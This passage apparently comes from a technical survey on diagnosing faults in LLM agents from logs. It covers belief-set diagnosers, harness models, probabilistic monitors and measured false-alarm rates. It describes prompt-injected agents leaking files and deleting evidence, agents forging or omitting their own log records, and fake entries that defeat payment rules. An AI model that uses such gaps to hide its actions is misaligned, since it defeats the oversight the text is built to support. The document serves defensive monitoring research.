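No monitor can have all three. "Sound" is stricter here than in "sound diagnoser", since it rules out both kinds of error.

The paper's sources are robots, but they could equally be the harness and the operating system of one agent. Suppose the rule is that the agent must not send a file out and then delete files. The harness reports the send and the operating system reports the deletion. The proof compares two runs:

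1. The agent sends a file and deletes others. The attacker blocks the record of the deletion.
2. The agent sends a file and deletes nothing, so there is no such record to block.

In both runs, the monitor has a record of the send but nothing from the operating system when the deadline comes, so it must give the same verdict in both. "No violation" is wrong in the first run and "violation" in the second. A monitor that must give a verdict on time and never be wrong therefore needs a third option, "unknown".

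The argument is the same as the one about mixed belief sets, but here the ambiguity comes from the missing record, and a complete log would have resolved it. The theorem also shows which changes could avoid this ambiguity. If one source observes all the necessary events, a monitor placed there can decide. If messages have a maximum delay, the absence of a message after that time is informative. A monitor without a deadline can wait until the evidence is complete, although it may wait forever.

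A diagnoser that can only raise an alarm or stay silent always gives an answer on time, so neither the tolerant rule nor the sound rule can be sound in this strict sense.

Kekatos and colleagues pair each verdict with a grade for how complete the evidence is. If any relevant record is unaccounted for, "no violation" becomes "unknown". A "violation" verdict stands, because every record that arrives is genuine and further events can't disprove the violation. In the tests with the robots, a central monitor that used whatever records it received wrongly reported "no violation" in three of nine incidents, while the full method never did. These tests compared the verdicts with those the same rules gave on the complete records, so they show how well the method handles missing evidence but not whether the rules were right.

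A diagnoser for the office agent could report gaps in the same way, separately from the belief set. The operator would then know to look for the missing record when there is a gap, and to ask the user when the log is complete but the verdict is uncertain, such as {S, L}.

### Absence and denied access

A collector can also create a gap without any message getting lost. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that ran continuously on one Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs. In the longest, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days, and the operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The macOS sandbox, which limits what a program may access, was blocking both the backup and the programs the operators used to list open files and access rights. Because they were blocked, the listing programs returned empty output,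 which the diagnostic system recorded as "normal/empty".

The operators eventually found the denials in the operating system's own log. Their collectors now store error messages separately and label such results as denied by the sandbox. The office agent's diagnoser should likewise treat "access denied" as a gap in the evidence. If its collector can't read the list of deletions, the log of an attack ends with the send and the tolerant diagnoser never raises an alarm. If the collector can't read the approvals, every approved send looks like a leak.

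Errors can also enter a log as if they were data. In another of Wu's cases, a bug wrote error messages into a file that should have contained summaries of notes. An LLM then read the file and sent its user an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. A diagnoser that takes its events from an LLM's summary could similarly receive a convincing but false event.

The operators tested a check by deliberately introducing a violation. The check didn't fail, and they found that 67 automatic checks had been running empty code for months and so had always passed. A diagnoser can be tested in a similar way, by deleting a record from a test log and seeing whether it reports the gap. Wu's study covers a single system, and the system's operators classified the failures themselves, so its statistics may not apply elsewhere. But the mistake with the sandbox could occur wherever a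 collector treats an empty result as proof that nothing happened.

### "Unknown" in a diagnostic tool for agents

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between absence and missing evidence into a tool that analyses an agent's run after it has ended. The tool works with five agent frameworks. It uses fixed rules instead of an LLM, so anyone with the same records and policy can recompute the diagnosis.

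AgentTriage treats an action's request and result as separate records with a shared identifier. An action can have the status attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. If the result is missing, the tool never counts the action as carried out. If the records needed to establish what happened to the decisive action are missing, the tool reports the run's outcome as "unknown due to insufficient trace". If only a single claim lacks support, it withholds that claim and keeps the outcome. In one example, an agent is asked to write to a protected file. To confirm the write, the tool requires the result record with the same identifier as the request, and the agent's statement that it has finished is not enough.

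Logging two records for each action also makes lost records easier to handle. If the office agent's harness logged both the request to send a file and its result, either record would leave a trace of the send if the other were lost. But the link between the two records is only as reliable as the identifier used to match them. Three of the five frameworks supply this identifier, and AgentTriage has to assign its own for the other two.

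In a test on 120 cases, AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis and its evidence right in 86%. An LLM given the same records and required to answer in the same form did so in 68%. About 4% of AgentTriage's claims lacked proper support. The test shows that fixed rules can produce checkable diagnoses, but it is weaker evidence about damaged logs. A separate test of whether the tool could record all five frameworks produced a complete package of evidence in each of its 159 runs. Ying and colleagues note that the tool can't detect an event outside the points where it records, so a complete package may still omit something the agent did.

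### Agents that can write to their own logs

All these methods assume that their sources are honest. AgentTriage's threat model excludes attackers who can alter the stored evidence, and Kekatos and colleagues assume that no source forges or changes its records. An agent that can write to its own log breaks both assumptions. The exploit that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI shows that an agent's ability to hide its actions is a practical concern.

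Such an agent can leave out an action and number the remaining records 1, 2, 3, so no gap appears. Its regular summaries would show the same false count. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that under-reporting by a source can be treated like the loss of a record only if an independent witness has recorded the event.

Inserted records are worse, because they can make the diagnoser rule out a fault that has occurred. Suppose the office agent has leaked a file and adds a false receipt to the log. The belief set changes from {S, L} to {S}, so the sound diagnoser withdraws its alarm. If the operating system then records a wipe, the set becomes empty and the diagnoser reports unmodelled behaviour. If the agent can suppress the wipe record, the diagnoser will permanently classify the agent as healthy.

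Adding these possibilities to the model doesn't make the alarms useful again. Ferguson and colleagues prove that unlimited losses and insertions can turn any finite log into any other, so the log contains no information. For the office agent, the belief set then always contains all six states, so the tolerant diagnoser never raises an alarm and the sound one always does.

The remedy is to find at least one source that the agent can't write to. If the agent controls the harness's log but not the operating system's, the diagnoser can ignore the harness's log and read only the wipes in the operating system's. As before, that is enough for the tolerant rule but leaves the sound rule's alarm on permanently. To make the sound rule useful again, the company would also need trustworthy records of fetches and replies, perhaps from a network proxy outside the agent's control.

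An agent can cause this kind of damage without meaning to hide anything. In one of Wu's incidents, an assistant saved a note about a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the system used for control. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short status code, which another component removed before delivery. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed. The operators now intercept any attempt by the agent's tools to write to such files. The diagnoser's logs, summaries and settings need the same protection.

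## Building the state model, and alarms by probability

Even with complete and accurate records, a diagnoser can reach wrong conclusions if its state model is wrong. The office agent's model is short enough to invent, but a real agent's model has to match a real system. A designer can write the model by hand from what they know about the system, or fit it to logs of earlier runs.

### Models written by hand

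Writing the state model by hand works best for what the harness controls, such as permissions, approvals and the order of steps in a workflow. These rules are already in the code, so the designer can look them up instead of predicting how an LLM will behave. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) write such a model for an agent that releases software. The agent plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and then deploys the new version.

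Their model is a Petri net, in which actions move marks between places. An action can happen only if the places it draws on hold enough marks. When a person approves a deployment, a mark appears in the place for approvals, and the deployment uses it up. A second deployment needs a second approval, whatever a planted instruction tells the agent. As a formula:

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0

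One place can hold any number of approvals, whereas a list of states like the office agent's would need a fixed maximum and a separate state for each number of approvals. A mark can also carry data, such as a fingerprint of the approved version, so that the agent can't use that approval to deploy a different version.

Gu and Zhu's harness works in-band. It carries out a tool call proposed by the LLM only if the call corresponds to an action in the net, its arguments pass a validator, the necessary marks are present and a supervisor permits it. The supervisor is a table computed before the agent runs. It rules out any action if an event that the harness can't refuse, such as an incident, could then lead to a forbidden state.

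This computation can also expose design errors. In one design of the release agent, a deployment finished automatically once started. If an incident then froze all releases, the new version would go live during the freeze. The computation showed that no safe supervisor could allow any deployment under this design. Gu and Zhu therefore split the deployment into two steps, so that the harness can still refuse to publish a version that is ready to go live. The resulting model has only 32 reachable states.

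They also simulated prompt injections, using a script in place of the LLM and 10,000 runs for each injection rate. By design, the net allows no deployment without an approval, so the harness never allowed an unauthorised one. For comparison, they simulated a filter that caught 70% or 90% of injected requests. Even without any injections, about 15% of runs with the filter ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes proposed deploying too early and the filter looked only for injections. The harness refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. The script never gave up after a refusal, but a real LLM might.

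The net determines which actions may happen, in what order and how often. It doesn't cover their content, so a permitted call can still carry a secret in its arguments.

### Assumptions about the running system

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the two match. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions for this, the last of which has two parts, and show what can happen if any of them fails:

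| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The net's initial state matches the system's | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each step changes the net and the system in matching ways | The harness mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy |
| Every state that the net permits is safe in reality | The designer forgot to forbid states in which a password has leaked |
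| No action bypasses the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
| Every relevant outside event reaches the net | An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the harness |

Gu and Zhu consider the second assumption the most likely to fail in practice, because translating tool calls into actions in the net is error-prone. If the harness receives an event that the net doesn't allow, it stops admitting actions and alerts a person, but an unreported event can't trigger this stop. Similarly, a diagnoser reports unmodelled behaviour when its belief set is empty.

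A diagnoser needs similar assumptions, but it can handle unreported events if its model includes them as hidden events. Gu and Zhu's harness requires the exact state of the net, and they leave partial observation to future work. If the office agent's user approved a send by phone, such a harness would find no mark for the approval and block the send. A diagnoser whose model includes unreported approvals would keep both possibilities in its belief set, that the user approved the send and that they did not.

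### AgentGuard

The harness's rules don't determine what an LLM does within them, for example how often it repeats a failed search. Researchers estimate such behaviour from logs.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns its model while the agent runs. A developer first lists the states and actions in a configuration file. AgentGuard then translates each tool call into a step between two states, counts how often each step has occurred and updates that step's probability. The result is a Markov decision process, a model that leaves the agent's choice of tool open but assigns probabilities to each tool's outcomes. The model checker Storm regularly computes figures such as the highest probability of success that any choice of tools could achieve. If a figure crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or start an automatic response.

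Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an LLM agent with 14 tools that fixes software bugs. The states are phases of the work, such as understanding the bug and trying to fix it. In one example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the expected number of steps to completion becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop. The paper is a proof of concept and gives no figures for how many faults AgentGuard detects or how many false alarms it raises.

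### TriCEGAR

Listing the states by hand is laborious, and the list can become outdated when the agent changes. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, derive the states from the log instead:

1. At each tool call, the program records the tool, its arguments and result, and some variables that the developer has selected, such as the number of files written.
2. It divides the recorded situations with a yes/no question about a variable, for example "has the agent written any files?" It chooses the question whose answer helps most to predict the agent's next tool.
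3. It divides each group again in the same way until no question helps enough. The remaining groups are the states, and the questions that lead to them form a tree.
4. It counts the transitions between these states and gives the resulting Markov decision process to Storm.

To choose a question, the program calculates its information gain:

gain = H(all) − [share(yes) × H(yes) + share(no) × H(no)]

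H is the entropy of the next tool, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent replies in half of the situations and sends a file in the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. A question gains the whole bit if it separates the two cases perfectly, and nothing if it leaves both groups evenly mixed. For the office agent, a useful question after a fetch would be whether the user has approved a send, but the program can't use it because the log doesn't contain the answer.

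Merging states can create paths that no real run has taken. If one run goes from reading to a certain state, and another goes from that state to a failure, the model also contains a path from reading to failure. Koohestani and colleagues describe a refinement step to address this but have not yet implemented it. When Storm finds a path to a violation that the log doesn't support, the program would split the state where the path departs from the recorded runs.

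Koohestani and colleagues tested the rest on a simple agent that reads and writes files. TriCEGAR learned from 1,000 normal runs and then checked 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies. It reports a run whose probability under the model is unusually low for the run's length. It detected runs with an abnormal length or an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but gave many false alarms about the ratio. They suspect that some states merge situations that are too different, which the refinement step should correct.

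The calculation uses the probability of each outcome given the tool the agent used. An agent that chooses an unusual tool but gets an ordinary result can therefore still look normal.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict violations of safety rules. A developer writes a rule, for example that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts in the rule define the states. In this example, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes have passed.

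ProbGuard counts the transitions between these states in practice runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and switched the stove on in the next step 31 times, so this transition has a probability of about 17%. The model is a Markov chain, which assigns a probability to every transition instead of leaving some as open choices. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

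Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that uses GPT-4o mini, with 30 practice runs for each task. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
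| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs, but it preserved about 80% of the completed tasks because an agent can continue after an unnecessary warning.

The second test used driving software that contains no LLM. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios and gave no false alarms on safe drives. Its warnings came between 0.01 and almost 16 seconds before the violation, and the shortest was too late to be useful. The false alarm rate on safe drives rose to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

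### Hidden states in learned models

AgentGuard, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard all read the agent's current state directly from recorded data. If they learned from the office agent's log, their models could have a single "file sent" state that covers both approved sends and leaks. A receipt would follow that state in most runs and a wipe in a few.

A hidden Markov model does separate them. It assigns probabilities to transitions between unobserved states and to the records each state produces. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) shows how to learn small monitors and verify that their alarms are correct, but it assumes full access to the hidden Markov model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves that its learned monitors converge to an ideal one. In its experiments, they were more accurate and cautious than the alternatives, especially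 those that used no model.

### A missing transition

The office agent's model assumes that an agent following a planted instruction always sends a file next. Suppose the designer has overlooked that such an agent can answer its user first to avoid suspicion.

After the fetch, the belief set is {E, A, D}. The agent moves to D and then replies. In the model only E allows a reply, so the set becomes {C}. The agent is still following the attacker's instruction, but neither rule now raises an alarm. The sound diagnoser withdraws the alarm it raised at the fetch, and a review queue would discard the case as proven healthy.

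If the agent sends the file next, the belief set becomes empty and the operator learns that the model is wrong, but only after the file has gone. If the agent fetches another page before sending, all its records fit the model and the operator doesn't notice the gap. If the planted instruction only tells the agent to give its user false advice, the records may never reveal the fault.

The designer can repair the model by adding fetch and reply transitions from D back to itself. After a fetch and a reply, the belief set is then {C, D}. The sound diagnoser no longer misses the fault, but its alarm also stays on after an ordinary task, and only a receipt can turn it off.

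A designer who isn't sure whether the agent can do something should include a transition for it, because a missing transition can break both guarantees, while an unnecessary one only makes the alarms less informative.

### Why a log cannot prove that an event is impossible

Models built only from logs tend to lack transitions that are possible but didn't occur in the logged runs. TriCEGAR, for example, treats every transition it hasn't observed as absent. If an agent follows a planted instruction in one run out of a hundred, the chance that it never does so in 30 practice runs is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. An event that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 1,000 runs.

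These figures assume that future runs resemble past ones. Attackers can invent instructions that nobody had tried when the company collected its log, so even a very long log may contain little information about attacks.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use smoothing to avoid zero probabilities for rare events:

P(t | s) = (nₛₜ + 1) / (nₛ + k)

Here nₛₜ is the number of observed transitions from state s to state t, nₛ is the total number of observed transitions from s, and k is the number of transitions from s that the developer considers possible. A possible transition that was never observed gets the probability 1 / (nₛ + k). The developer must use knowledge of the system to decide which transitions are possible.

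The researchers also calculated how many practice runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but the experiment used 30. With smoothing, the driving scenarios would need an impractically large number, so the researchers used plain frequencies there, which give unseen transitions a probability of zero. This guarantee is weaker and would need 185 to 1,016 runs. Neither guarantee covers a poor choice of states. For example, if a model leaves out how long the stove has been on, more runs can't correct its predictions.

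A designer can prove from the harness, but not from a log, that an agent can't take an action. If the harness gives the agent no tool for deleting files and the operating system denies it permission to delete them, the designer can safely leave deletions out of the model. For a diagnoser, it is therefore best to derive the possible transitions from what the harness and the operating system permit, and to use logs only to estimate how likely each one is.

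### Giving each state a probability

A belief set lists the possible states but not how likely each one is. Suppose the company has reviewed many of the office agent's tasks and found that after a fetch, the agent replies in 89% of cases, gets approval for a send in 10% and follows a planted instruction in 1%. The diagnoser can then keep a probability for each state and update it with a Bayes filter.

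Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, run such a filter outside an LLM to help it plan. It has two steps, prediction and correction:

b̄(t) = Σₛ T(t | s) · b(s)

b′(t) = Z(e | t) · b̄(t) / Σᵤ Z(e | u) · b̄(u)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s. For the office agent, T(t | s) is the probability that hidden events take it from s to t before the next record, and Z(e | t) is the probability that that record is e if the agent is in t. The prediction step uses T to calculate the probability of each state the agent may have reached. The correction step multiplies each of these probabilities by Z(e | t), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

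After a fetch, the agent is in E. If the next record is a send, the calculation is:

| State before the send | Predicted probability | Probability of a send | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 91% |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.11 ≈ 9% |

The send moves the agent from A to S or from D to L. This rules out the most common healthy explanation, so the probability of a leak rises from 1% to about 9%.

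Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake. In this example, that version would have kept all the probability on E. Since E doesn't allow a send, the products would have summed to zero and the program would have had to divide by zero. The same happens whenever the belief set is empty, so the diagnoser must check for a zero total and report unmodelled behaviour.

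Probabilities can also use records that don't change a set-based diagnoser's belief set. In the model with pings, the belief set stays at {S, L} as long as only pings arrive. Suppose that after an approved send, the next record is a receipt with probability 0.9 and a ping with probability 0.1, while after a leak it is a wipe with probability 0.2 and a ping with probability 0.8. Each ping then multiplies the odds of a leak by eight. The probability of a leak rises from 9% to 44% after one ping, 86% after two and 98% after three, because a receipt would normally have arrived by then after an approved send.

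Diagnosability also has a probabilistic form. According to *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, Thorsley and Teneketzis call a fault A-diagnosable if the probability that it remains undetected becomes sufficiently small within a finite delay. The leak in the ping model is not diagnosable in the strict sense, because the agent may never delete anything. But it is A-diagnosable, because with the probabilities above, the chance of seeing no wipe falls to 11% after ten records and about 1% after twenty.

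### From probabilities to alarms

To turn a probability into a decision, the operator needs to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of a fault, c_false the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed fault. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_false. The expected cost of silence is p · c_miss. The diagnoser should raise an alarm if silence would cost more:

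p · c_miss > (1 − p) · c_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If a missed leak is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a fault probability of 1/51, or about 2%. After a fetch, the probability of a fault is 1%, so the diagnoser raises no alarm. After a send, it is 9%, so the diagnoser raises an alarm even though the send was probably approved.

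On average, 200 tasks with outside text would produce 178 replies, 20 approved sends and two leaks. The diagnoser would raise 22 alarms, 20 of them false, for a total penalty of 20. Ignoring every send would avoid that penalty but miss both leaks, for a penalty of 100. The sound rule would raise an alarm in all 200 tasks.

A threshold also helps with the repaired model, in which a diverted agent may answer its user first. If it does so half the time, the probability of D after a fetch and a reply is 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.6%. This is below the threshold, so the alarm doesn't stay on after every ordinary task. Over many such tasks, the probability levels off at about 1.3%, because a diverted agent would probably have sent the file by then.

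The loss from a missed fault should include only damage that an alarm can still prevent. The diagnoser reads the log entry for a send after the file has been sent, too late for an alarm to stop it. If an alarm can then prevent only some deletions, with a loss of 5, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and a fault probability of 9% no longer justifies an alarm. If the harness applies the threshold just before the send, the full loss of 50 counts.

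Different responses can have different thresholds too. If the loss is 1 for sending a case to a reviewer by mistake and 20 for killing a healthy agent, the thresholds are 2% and 29%. At a fault probability of 9%, the diagnoser should request a review but let the agent continue.

Sometimes it is better to wait for another record. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their filter on a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the door without the tiger earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100, so opening a door gains points on average only if the player is more than 91% sure. Listening loses one point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Two sounds from the same side make the player 97% sure. When GPT-4o received the filter's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 games. Without them, it never listened and succeeded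 in 32. In a harder task with 64 hidden states, the filter made no clear difference to the score.

### The two rules as extreme thresholds

The sound rule has a threshold of 0 and raises an alarm whenever the probability of a fault is greater than 0. The tolerant rule has a threshold of 1 and raises an alarm only when that probability is 1. The threshold approaches 0 as missed faults become more and more harmful compared with false alarms, and approaches 1 as false alarms become more and more harmful compared with missed faults.

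With any threshold between 0 and 1, the diagnoser raises an alarm whenever the tolerant one does, and only when the sound one does. However, it loses the tolerant diagnoser's guarantee against false alarms and the sound one's guarantee against missed faults. At a threshold of 2%, for example, it misses a diversion that has just followed a fetch and raises a false alarm after an approved send.

The correspondence also requires every state in the belief set to have a probability above 0. If a learned model gives the transition from E to D a probability of 0, the diagnoser can't report a leak after a send, even at the lowest threshold. Rounding can cause the same error during a long run by turning a very small probability into 0. The diagnoser should therefore store the belief set separately from the probabilities.

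### When the probabilities are wrong

The diagnoser raises an alarm at the send if the ratio of diversions to approvals exceeds c_false / c_miss, which is 1/50 here. If approvals have a probability of 0.10, the decision changes only when the probability of a diversion falls below 0.002. The estimate of 0.01 could therefore be five times too high without changing the decision.

The company would need about 1,500 tasks without a single diversion to show with 95% confidence that the diversion rate is below 0.002. Reviewers would have to check each task, since the log doesn't show which sends the users approved.

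The amount of data can also change the decision. Suppose reviewers examine 100 tasks and find 90 replies, ten approved sends and no diversions. With smoothing, the probability of a leak after a send is 1/12, or about 8%, and the diagnoser raises an alarm. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the probability is 1/102, or about 1%, and the diagnoser raises no alarm. This is reasonable if future tasks resemble past ones. But if attackers begin to target the company the next day, the diagnoser will miss their first leaks because its estimate is based on tasks with no diversions.

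A wrong probability is also harder to notice than a missing transition, which may lead to an empty belief set. To catch a wrong probability, the operator has to compare predictions with outcomes. If the model is right, about one in eleven alarms with a probability of 9% should be a real leak. Reviewers can check this over several weeks, but the check doesn't cover faults that never raised an alarm. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test their filter with wrong starting probabilities but did not run the experiment. A guarantee like the one calculated for ProbGuard would be too coarse for the office agent, because it allows an error of up to 0.1, five times the 2% threshold.

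One solution is to use probabilities only where a wrong estimate can't break a guarantee. Gu and Zhu do this for agents that try again after the harness refuses a request. In their example, a planted instruction makes the release agent likely to request deployment after the tests are finished but before the security scan is. If the probability of this request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, the harness makes the agent run the scan first, which reduces the expected number of refusals. If the estimate is wrong, the agent wastes some LLM calls, but the net still blocks every unapproved deployment.

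A diagnoser can similarly use the tolerant rule to decide when to stop agents, send every mixed belief set to the review queue, and use probabilities only to order the cases in that queue. A wrong probability could then delay a review, but it could not stop a healthy agent or remove a faulty one from the queue.

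## False alarms and missed faults measured on LLM agents

Most published detectors for LLM agents do not keep a belief set. Some check fixed rules, while others score how unusual or risky a run looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. ProbGuard and TriCEGAR have a state model, but they track a single current state instead of all the states that fit the records.

Tests of these detectors show how well researchers have so far separated healthy runs from faulty ones using the records that agents leave. They also reveal faults that leave too little evidence, which would also be a problem for a belief-set diagnoser. The tests can't confirm or refute the guarantees of the tolerant and sound rules, because those guarantees are proved from the model and the log.

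A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, and the threshold at which researchers measure them is called the operating point. Many papers also give the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use.

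### Formal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of the kind that a diagnoser's designer might write. They took runs that other researchers had recorded and fed the tool calls to MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against formulas. Their five rules require an approval before any action that deletes something, switches off protection, pays money, sends data out or changes a device or its settings. In the notation used above for alarms, the rule for deletions is:

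G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))

Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and office work while attackers plant instructions in the text the agents read. AgentDojo checks whether each attack achieved its goal, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. In the GPT-4o runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 runs without an attack.

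The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, where a series of harmless-looking steps leads up to a harmful one. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs are harmful because of what the agent writes, which rules about actions can't detect.

The false alarms on AgentDojo arise largely because each agent receives one message from its user and then works alone, so the user can't approve anything. The rules therefore fire at every risky action, much as a sound diagnoser raises an alarm at {S, L} because the log doesn't show whether the user approved the send. Unlike a sound diagnoser with a complete model, the rules also missed 30% of the successful attacks, because none of the agent's calls in those runs belonged to one of the five kinds of action.

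The problem was clearest in banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of benign runs, because paying bills is part of a banking agent's job. A rule against all unapproved payments had a detection rate of 79.2% and raised false alarms on 44% of benign runs. A more specific rule, which allowed payments to anyone who had already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data, reduced false alarms to 24% of benign runs but lowered detection to 70.0%.

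An attacker could defeat this improved rule by planting a line that looked like an account entry. When the researchers added such a line to the runs the rule had flagged, the rule stopped flagging 94% of them. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and both error rates stayed the same.

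*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) states without this context that formal monitors "fire on 29.3% of benign runs". The figure and description match the AgentDojo experiment, where 29.3% was the false alarm rate for a single model (36 of 123 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%). Rates for other models ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. The experiment tested five broad rules on data without approvals, so the figure doesn't apply to formal monitors in general.

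### Skynet and its separate datasets

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much lower false alarm rate in *SKYNET*. Their detector turns each run into a graph of steps, linked by the order of events, the flow of data and the delegation of tasks between agents. It is trained only on healthy runs, which it sorts into 150 groups. A new run's score is its squared distance from the centre of the nearest group, and the researchers set the threshold so that under 1% of healthy runs should exceed it.

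Skynet flagged about five of 562 healthy test runs, or 0.89%. With the same threshold, it caught all 111 attacks from Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 runs with ordinary agent errors from AgentErrorBench, and 82.7% of the 497 mixed cases from ATBench. Overall, it caught 89.4% of the anomalies. It did worst on instructions planted in text the agent read and on some of the agents' own errors, because those runs looked most like healthy ones.

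However, all the healthy runs came from a fourth dataset, ETO, so a detector that merely recognised a run's dataset could have scored just as well. The researchers chose independently produced datasets to avoid tailoring the test to their method. They also removed text and differences in graph size from the data for the competing graph detectors, but other differences may remain, such as the tools the agents used. A better test would use healthy and faulty runs of the same agents on the same tasks.

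*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a test closer to this, which applied a different monitor to both the safe and the unsafe runs of ATBench. That monitor caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs, compared with Skynet's 82.7%. The two monitors work differently, so the choice of healthy runs may explain only part of the gap.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Dubey's monitor also learns only from healthy runs, but it evaluates a run step by step. At each step it predicts measurements of the next one, including features of the agent's text, the LLM's uncertainty about its words and details of the action. The difference between prediction and measurement is the surprise. A small surprise at one step means little, so the monitor adds them up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

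Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Sₜ is the sum after step t, starting from S₀ = 0, and zₜ is the surprise on a scale where 0 is typical of healthy runs. Subtracting the constant κ at every step keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The sum can't fall below 0, so a long healthy period can't offset later surprise and hide a fault.

In the following example, κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3. The agent's behaviour changes at step 3.

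| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The alarm comes at step 6. A detector that checked each step separately against a threshold of 2 would have raised no alarm. Dubey's monitor keeps separate sums for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and raises an alarm when the largest sum passes the threshold. To allow about 5% false alarms, it records the highest sum in each of a set of healthy runs and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of those runs exceed.

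Unlike a belief set, the sum doesn't depend on whether a healthy explanation exists. It can cross the threshold when a healthy agent has an unusual task, and may never cross it during an attack made up of ordinary steps.

This monitor's best-known result is that it detects 71% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. The paper's abstract gives this figure for 2,823 recorded agent runs, but according to the main text it comes from a simulation in which a program generated the measurements without an LLM. The monitor caught 70.7% of the simulated faults, with 4.4% false alarms. Dubey warns that no claim about deployed agents is based on this simulation.

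The results on real agents were weaker. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). On AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another research group, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. One reason is that 61% of these failures ended within three steps of their onset, leaving CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence.

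The monitor also needed retraining for each type of agent. After training on agents that used one LLM, it flagged 75% of healthy runs by agents that used a different LLM, and its AUROC was 0.527. When Dubey retrained it on healthy runs by agents with the second LLM, the AUROC rose to 0.885. A company that changes its agent's LLM would therefore need to retrain such a monitor on new healthy runs before relying on it.

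For comparison, Dubey tested an LLM judge, which reads the records and decides whether the agent has gone wrong. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the faults, with about 5% false alarms. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which it had received corrupted data. The CUSUM monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same runs, so the two methods could complement each other.

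Simple checks did better than either method on a narrower set of tasks. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another verifies that the agent made all the required calls. Dubey wrote them after studying some of the failures, then collected 120 new runs to test them. Together, the checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs.

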